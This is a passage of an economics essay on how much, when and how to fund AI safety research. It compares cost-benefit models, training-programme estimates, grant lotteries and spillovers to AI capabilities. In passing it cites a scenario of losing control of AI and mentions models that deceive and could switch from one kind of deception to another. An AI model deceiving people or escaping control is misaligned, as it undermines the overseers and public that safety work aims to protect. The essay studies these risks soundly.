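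With these numbers, the best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP a year. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with parameters drawn from wide ranges. The best spending level averaged 8.1 percent of GDP, but in a third of the simulations it was zero, mostly because the risk was low or spending did little to reduce it. The value of a life is based on data, but Jones chose φ and k, and took δ₀ from the range of expert opinion.

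The baseline result, spending 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years, is hard to reconcile with its own inputs. The total is more than a year and a half of GDP. Yet spending a full year's GDP, about $85,000 per person, would lower everyone's risk of death by a quarter of a percentage point, which is worth $25,000 per person at $10 million a life. The reason seems to be that the March 2025 version includes ten years of spending when calculating the reduction in risk, but only one year when calculating the consumption people give up. If all ten years are counted as a cost, the first dollar returns about 42 cents, and the best amount to spend is zero.

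The case for heavy spending still holds if the risk is higher. In a survey of AI researchers that Jones cites, the median estimate of the risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. At 5 percent, the corrected model gives a return of about $2 on the first dollar and an optimal spending rate of about 8 percent of GDP a year.

Impatient_Longtermist (2025) summarised the paper in a pseudonymous forum post, *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, meaning by a factor of more than a thousand. One reader replied that charities in poor countries save lives for about $5,000 per life. That is a good objection for a donor who can give anywhere, but less so for a government deciding how to protect its own residents. Another reader asked how much risk each dollar was supposed to remove, and feared that a sudden $100 billion a year would do more harm than good. This objection is harder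 to answer because k is an assumption, and Jones said in an interview with Gilson (2026) that he could not give the exact number.

The estimate also depends on the shape of the risk equation, because safety spending is tiny compared with GDP. Suppose safety funders spend $2 billion a year, close to what philanthropists expect to give in 2026, for ten years. Jones's exponential equation assumes that spending a year's US GDP, about $29 trillion, would remove half of the removable risk. By that equation, the $20 billion would remove 0.05 percent. No data favour this curve over one on which the risk removed rises with spending to the power 0.4. If a year's GDP still removes half, the same $20 billion would remove 2.7 percent on the second curve, more than fifty times as much.

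Other economists have asked what a reduction in risk is worth. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, calculate that even with a risk estimate near the bottom of the expert range, society should be willing to give up at least 10 percent of consumption each year to avoid the risk. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies far more government spending on catastrophic risks. Neither argument shows that research can reduce the risk at that price.

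### When to spend

Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, modelled a funder who wants the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human abilities, to go well. The funder's spending x adds to a stock of research R according to

dR/dt = x^0.3 − 0.03 R

This is the law of motion with λ = 0.3 and β = 1, except that the last term makes 3 percent of the stock obsolete each year. A second stock measures influence over AI developers and decays at 25 percent a year. The two stocks together determine how prepared the world is, and the probability of success is an S-shaped function of preparedness.

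Cook and Corlouer concluded that funders should spend between 5 and 35 percent of their capital each year. At the time, funders were spending at most 3 percent. The model's inputs are Cook's guesses, and he wrote that he had thought about each for at least five minutes, "sometimes no more". His 90 percent interval for the exponent of 0.3 runs from 0.1 to 0.6, and his interval for the effect of existing research corresponds to a β from 0 to 2.5. Another model, *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, gives a best spending rate of no more than 5 percent even if AGI comes early, but its author says the model is not correct.

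One of Cook and Corlouer's calculations approximates a marginal return. They assumed that funders had $4 billion for AI risk and found that adding 10 percent, or $400 million, raised the discounted probability of success from 31.7 to 33.2 percent. A percentage point therefore costs about $270 million, compared with about $84 trillion at the starting rate in Jones's baseline. This is partly because Cook and Corlouer assume a much larger danger, but even the share of the risk that a dollar removes differs several thousandfold between the two models.

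### What training programmes produce

The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, compared ways of bringing people into the field. Its *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* (2023) measures benefits in quality-adjusted research years. Each represents a year of present-day work by an average research scientist at peak productivity, on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness (making models resist inputs designed to fool them).

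The simplest example is a $200,000 programme for ten undergraduates. Each has a 2 percent chance of becoming a scientist with a 58-year career, and without the programme would work on something irrelevant to safety. The programme yields 10 × 0.02 × 58 = 11.6 research years, or 58 per million dollars. The full models also include each group's ability, choice of topic, and chances of entering and leaving the profession. They treat research as 20 percent less valuable for every year it is delayed.

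| Programme | Cost | Research years per $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship for high school students | $9 million | 4.7 |
| Summer course for undergraduates | $330,000 | 19 |
| Supporting one PhD student for five years | $250,000 | 35 |
| Student group at a top university | $350,000 | 140 |
| Supporting one research scientist for a year | $500,000 | 170 |
| Research stipends for undergraduates | $50,000 | 340 |

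The scientist in the table produces 84 research years in one year because the Center assumed that this person is ten times as able as the average and works on a topic ten times as relevant as robustness. The figure for undergraduate stipends started at 18,000, and adjustments for productivity, careers outside AI and delay reduced it about fiftyfold. The Center based its inputs, which it calls "first-pass guesses", on practitioner surveys and staff judgement.

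These models estimate how much research effort (I in the law of motion) a dollar buys, but not what that effort discovers or how much it helps later researchers. Even the estimates of effort are uncertain. Arb Research surveyed participants in AI Safety Camp, a training programme, and estimated that 7.9 percent became safety researchers because of the camp, or 1.6 percent if none of the people who didn't respond had done so. The lower figure makes the cost of each new researcher about five times as high.

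### Does reducing risk get harder?

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models an AI company that divides its computing between customers, capability research and safety research. Safety knowledge, S, multiplies the danger in every later month by e^(−S). The company starts with 5 percent of its computing on safety research. At that allocation, half of safety learning would continue without dedicated computing, and the other half is proportional to the square root of safety's share, so doubling the share to 10 percent speeds up learning by about a fifth.

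In Gan's main scenario, the chance of losing control of AI is 75 percent if development continues at full speed. Moving computing power from customers to safety research, and shifting more of it early on, reduces that chance to 51 percent. Gan describes these results as conditional. He set the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause would cut the risk from 75 to 40 percent, figures he took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

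Jones's, Cook and Corlouer's, and Gan's models look quite different, but they share an assumption about difficulty. Let A be the factor by which research has reduced the removable risk. For Cook and Corlouer, let it be the factor by which research has improved the odds of success, leaving aside influence and obsolescence. The law of motion then has these parameters:

| Model | λ | β | Basis for the effectiveness of spending |
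|---|---|---|---|
| Jones | 1 | 0 | A range Jones chose |
| Cook and Corlouer | 0.3 | 0 | Cook's guesses |
| Gan | 0.25 at the starting share | 0 | Another group's risk judgement |

β is 0 here even though it was 1 for Cook and Corlouer's stock of research, because each unit added to that stock improves the odds by the same percentage. With β at zero, halving the risk a second time is as easy as halving it the first time. Most of the estimates from other fields are above zero. Suppose constant effort halves the removable risk in five years. After 20 years, 6 percent of it remains if β is 0, but 14 percent remains if β is 0.5. If safety research resembles chess programming in this respect, these models are too optimistic about large, sustained budgets.

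### Money that follows alarm

Replacing these assumptions with estimates would take data on funding and results. Simultaneity could bias the estimates in either direction, depending on the measure of output.

Donors give more when AI seems dangerous, such as after alarming incidents or a newly discovered failure, and the problems in those years are harder than usual. If output is measured as the reduction in harmful incidents, a regression of output on funding will make the funding look useless or even harmful. Donors also become more alarmed when a much more capable model appears. If output is measured by a benchmark on which capable models score well anyway, the regression will attribute to the funding an improvement that came from capability research. Donors whose wealth comes from AI companies add to this second bias, since they have the most to give when AI is advancing fastest.

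A better comparison would use money that appeared or vanished for reasons unrelated to the research. Cook and Corlouer's estimate of $4 billion included part of the fortune of Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed a few weeks after they published. Some people had already received grants from its foundation, while others had only been promised them. Comparing these two groups would show the effect of funding better than looking at the field's total output, because ChatGPT came out in the same month as the collapse and changed the field for everyone.

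### A lottery for grants

A funder can create such a comparison deliberately by holding a lottery among applicants close to the funding threshold. Suppose there are 200 of them and, after funding the clearly better applications as usual, the funder has money for 100. If it draws lots to choose the 100, alarm, difficulty and the reviewers' ability to spot talent affect winners and losers alike.

The size of the study determines how small an effect it can detect. If the logarithm of output has a standard deviation of 1, the difference between the averages of two groups of 100 has a standard error of √(1/100 + 1/100) = 0.14. For the study to have an 80 percent chance of finding an effect at the usual 5 percent significance level, the true effect must be at least 2.8 standard errors, or 0.40, which means the grant has to raise output by about 50 percent.

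Many worthwhile grants would do less than that. If λ is 0.4, a grant that doubles a researcher's resources raises output by 32 percent. The lottery with 200 applicants would have only an even chance of detecting that effect, and an 80 percent chance would require about 410 applicants. If safety researchers differ as much as American professors believe they do, with a standard deviation of about 1.3, the 200-applicant lottery could detect only effects above 67 percent. The grantmaking.ai competition funded 33 of 91 endorsed projects, which would have been too small a sample even if the projects had been chosen at random.

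Good records of applicants' earlier work make the estimate more precise. If output before the grant has a correlation of 0.7 with output afterwards, adjusting for it cuts the unexplained variance roughly in half, and 200 applicants are enough to detect a 33 percent effect. As with the NIH grants, the funder also needs to record the money that winners and losers receive from other sources. Some applicants will produce nothing, so it is sensible to choose, before the draw, a method of analysis that allows zeros.

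The lottery estimates the effect of one more grant on its recipient. This helps funders decide where to put the threshold, but the estimate leaves out feedback, the effect of the recipient's research on later research.

#### Following the results to other people

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that society probably gets too little exploratory safety research, because whoever does it pays large costs up front while much of the benefit goes to others. A follow-up evaluation that counts only the grantees' own papers would miss the benefit to others, which is what justifies outside funding.

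To track reuse, evaluators would first list everything each applicant produced, funded or not, including software, data, tests and trained people. After one, three and five years, evaluators who don't know which applicants were funded would look for later work that used each item. They should separate use from mention, since a paper can cite a tool without running it. For a sample of cases, they should ask users what they would have done without the item. If an equivalent tool appeared two months later, the funded one saved two months. Evaluators should then trace the work that built on the first round of reuse and check which developers adopted any of it.

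A test with AI agents would be faster and much cheaper than waiting five years. A funder could give some teams of agents a library that includes the grantees' results and others the same library without them, then compare how well they repair a known failure. Chen and colleagues ran each of their similar comparisons only once. If the results of identical runs have a standard deviation of 6 percentage points, which is a guess, 23 runs in each group would be enough to detect a gain of 5 points. At $960 a run, the 46 runs would cost about $44,000, not counting chips. This test covers only reuse by AI.

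### Research with a deadline

Safety results may matter only if they arrive before a certain date. Suppose all that counts is the knowledge stock at date T, when a developer deploys a system that could cause a catastrophe. In the solved law of motion, A(T)^β then depends on effort only through the sum of I^λ over the years up to T. An extra unit of effort at time t adds λ I(t)^(λ−1) to that sum. Nothing else about the date matters, so the unit's value is proportional to

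I(t)^(λ−1)

The knowledge stock alone gives no reason to spend early. Early findings help everyone who comes later, but early researchers also leave harder problems to their successors.

When λ is below 1, crowding makes a unit of effort add more in a year when fewer people are working. If effort doubles every year and λ is 0.5, a unit spent one year earlier adds 2^0.5 ≈ 1.4 times as much. The table includes a growth rate of 2.8-fold a year, the rise Coefficient Giving expects in its safety commitments from 2025 to 2026.

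| Growth of effort each year | λ = 0.3 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Doubles | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| Rises 2.8-fold | 2.1 | 1.7 | 1.2 |

These figures are for a unit of effort, but a donor who waits can also invest the money. At a 10 percent return, the advantage of giving a year earlier falls from 1.41 to 1.29. If one donor controlled the whole field, spending should grow at the rate of return divided by 1 − λ. With a 6 percent return and a λ of 0.4, that is 10 percent a year, far slower than the field is growing now. Since the field can't borrow from its future donors, donors who already have money should lean towards spending it soon.

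#### Tools and training

When a result makes later research easier in proportion to A, the net difficulty parameter already includes the benefit, and timing again makes no difference. But some tools and all training add to effort separately, so timing matters. Suppose one researcher-year of teaching produces one new researcher. The field then gives up one year of work and gets four in return if five years are left, but only breaks even if two are left. *The case for AI safety capacity building work* claims that many people who take jobs at large safety organisations would achieve more by founding organisations that train others, but whether they would depends on how much time remains.

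Better tools from outside the field are a reason to wait. If general AI progress doubles the research a dollar buys each year, spending also doubles each year, and λ is 0.5, the benefit of waiting for better tools exactly cancels the benefit of spending before the field gets more crowded. This could apply to work that AI agents already do well. It applies less to choosing problems or designing tests, where progress is still limited by people.

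#### Ord's reasons

Toby Ord (2014) set out the main considerations in words in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*. He gave one reason to work later, nearsightedness, meaning that people who start decades ahead may choose the wrong problem or solve one that others would have solved anyway. His reasons to work earlier were to correct a field's course, improve one's own skills, attract more people and start work that has to proceed in stages. He thought early research on a specific risk might have less than a tenth of the value it would have later, while early work that helps the field grow might be worth ten times as much.

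In response to the suggestion that early workers gain by taking the easiest problems, a reader pointed out that this leaves fewer easy problems for others, so the effects should cancel. The law of motion gives the same answer, but it doesn't account for Ord's stages. It assumes that a thousand people can do in a year whatever a hundred could do in a longer time, with some loss from duplication. But a three-year experiment that starts a year before the deadline can't finish in time.

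Ord was writing when experts expected human-level AI around 2040 to 2050. With less time left, nearsightedness matters less, and so does growth, because new people have fewer years to contribute. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* suggests that building up a safety research community in China is more valuable if timelines are long, and that detailed plans based on existing techniques are more valuable if they are short.

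The deadline is uncertain, which favours early work. If it has a 10 percent chance of arriving each year, work planned for next year has a 10 percent chance of coming too late. The danger may also build up gradually, which is another reason to start early. In Gan's model, knowledge reduces the risk in every month after researchers acquire it, so a result that arrives halfway through the period can't reduce the risk in the first half. But obsolescence favours later work. Cook guessed that only 1 to 30 percent of research on the language models of 2022 would still be useful if AGI arrived in 2050.

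### When safety research speeds up AI

The return could also be smaller than it appears, or negative, if safety results make AI more capable. A technique that makes a model follow instructions reliably also makes it a better product. Developers may then deploy it sooner, earn more money and build the next model faster. If the technique prevents small failures but not large ones, it may also remove the warnings that would have made developers cautious.

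One reply is that some safety research has little commercial value, such as tests for deception in models that don't exist yet. A weaker reply is that companies have good reason to develop commercially useful techniques anyway, so outside funding changes little. If so, funding such work does little harm but also little good. The outcome also depends on how AI fails. A partial solution is useful if danger falls steadily as safety improves. But if a system is either safe or catastrophic, a partial solution might mainly persuade people to deploy the system.

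Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, give a condition for when growth in both kinds of research makes the world safer. In their model of competing developers:

- Safety rises by a percent when spending on safety rises by 1 percent.
- Performance rises by b percent when spending on performance rises by 1 percent.
- Safety falls by c percent when performance rises by 1 percent, because more powerful systems are harder to make safe.

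Raising both budgets by 1 percent therefore changes safety by a − bc percent. More spending on everything improves safety only if

a > bc

Suppose a is 0.3, b is 0.5 and c is 1. Doubling both budgets then reduces safety by 13 percent. To keep safety constant, the logarithm of the safety budget has to grow bc/a = 1.67 times as fast as the logarithm of the performance budget. If performance spending triples in a year, safety spending must rise more than sixfold.

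The same framework can include a spillover from safety research to performance. If 1 percent more safety spending also raises performance by k percent, the net effect on safety is a − ck. With the numbers above, safety research is harmful only if k exceeds 0.3. If k is 0.1, a third of the benefit is lost, so an estimate that ignores the spillover will be too high even though the funding still improves safety.

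Nobody has measured c or k. Jensen and colleagues assume that safety follows a power law in computing, and they acknowledge that far less research supports this than the corresponding law for performance. They checked most of their results by solving many numerical cases rather than by proof. One of their results is that subsidising a developer's computing often makes a disaster more likely if the developer is only somewhat more worried about safety than its rivals, because the subsidy intensifies the race.

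### From research output to lower risk

Even if funders allocated grants by a perfect lottery, comparing winners with losers would measure only the effect of funding on papers, tools or repaired failures. A result reduces the risk from AI only if developers adopt it, it works on models more capable than those the researchers tested, and the failure it repairs would otherwise have caused harm.

Suppose a method removes 80 percent of a failure, developers responsible for half of the risk adopt it, it has a 50 percent chance of working on future models, and the failure accounts for 20 percent of the total risk. The total risk then falls by 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 4 percent. If each of the last three figures is half as large, it falls by only 0.5 percent. This calculation holds only if a dangerous model has no other way to cause the same harm. If the model can switch from one kind of deception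 to another, fixing the first may not reduce the risk at all.

The value of a result also depends on how likely success already is. On an S-shaped curve like Cook and Corlouer's, a small improvement in preparedness raises the probability of success, Q, in proportion to Q(1 − Q). A funder who thinks the chance of success is 50 percent would therefore value a grant about five times as much as one who thinks it is 5 or 95 percent, even if they agree about everything the grant will produce.

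Developers can measure parts of this step for failures that already happen. A developer could apply a new safeguard to a random half of its users and compare harmful incidents per million uses between the two halves. No such data exist for a catastrophe that has never happened. Funders can ask forecasters how much a specific result would change the risk, and test the forecasters on earlier steps, such as whether a major developer will adopt a method within two years. Accurate forecasts of adoption are some evidence of good judgement, but they don't show that anyone can predict a catastrophe.

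If a life is valued at $10 million, lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth about $34 trillion to Americans alone. A $1 billion safety programme would therefore be worth its cost if it lowered the risk by 0.00003 of a percentage point. No study could detect a change that small, whether it was a decrease or an increase. For a large programme, knowing whether the effect is positive matters more than estimating its size.

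A funder choosing between grants that address the same failure can often skip this step. If developers are equally likely to adopt the results, the same uncertain factor multiplies the benefit of every grant and cancels, so the funder can rank the grants by measured output and reuse alone. The factor doesn't cancel when a funder compares work on deception with work on biological weapons, or AI safety grants with malaria grants.
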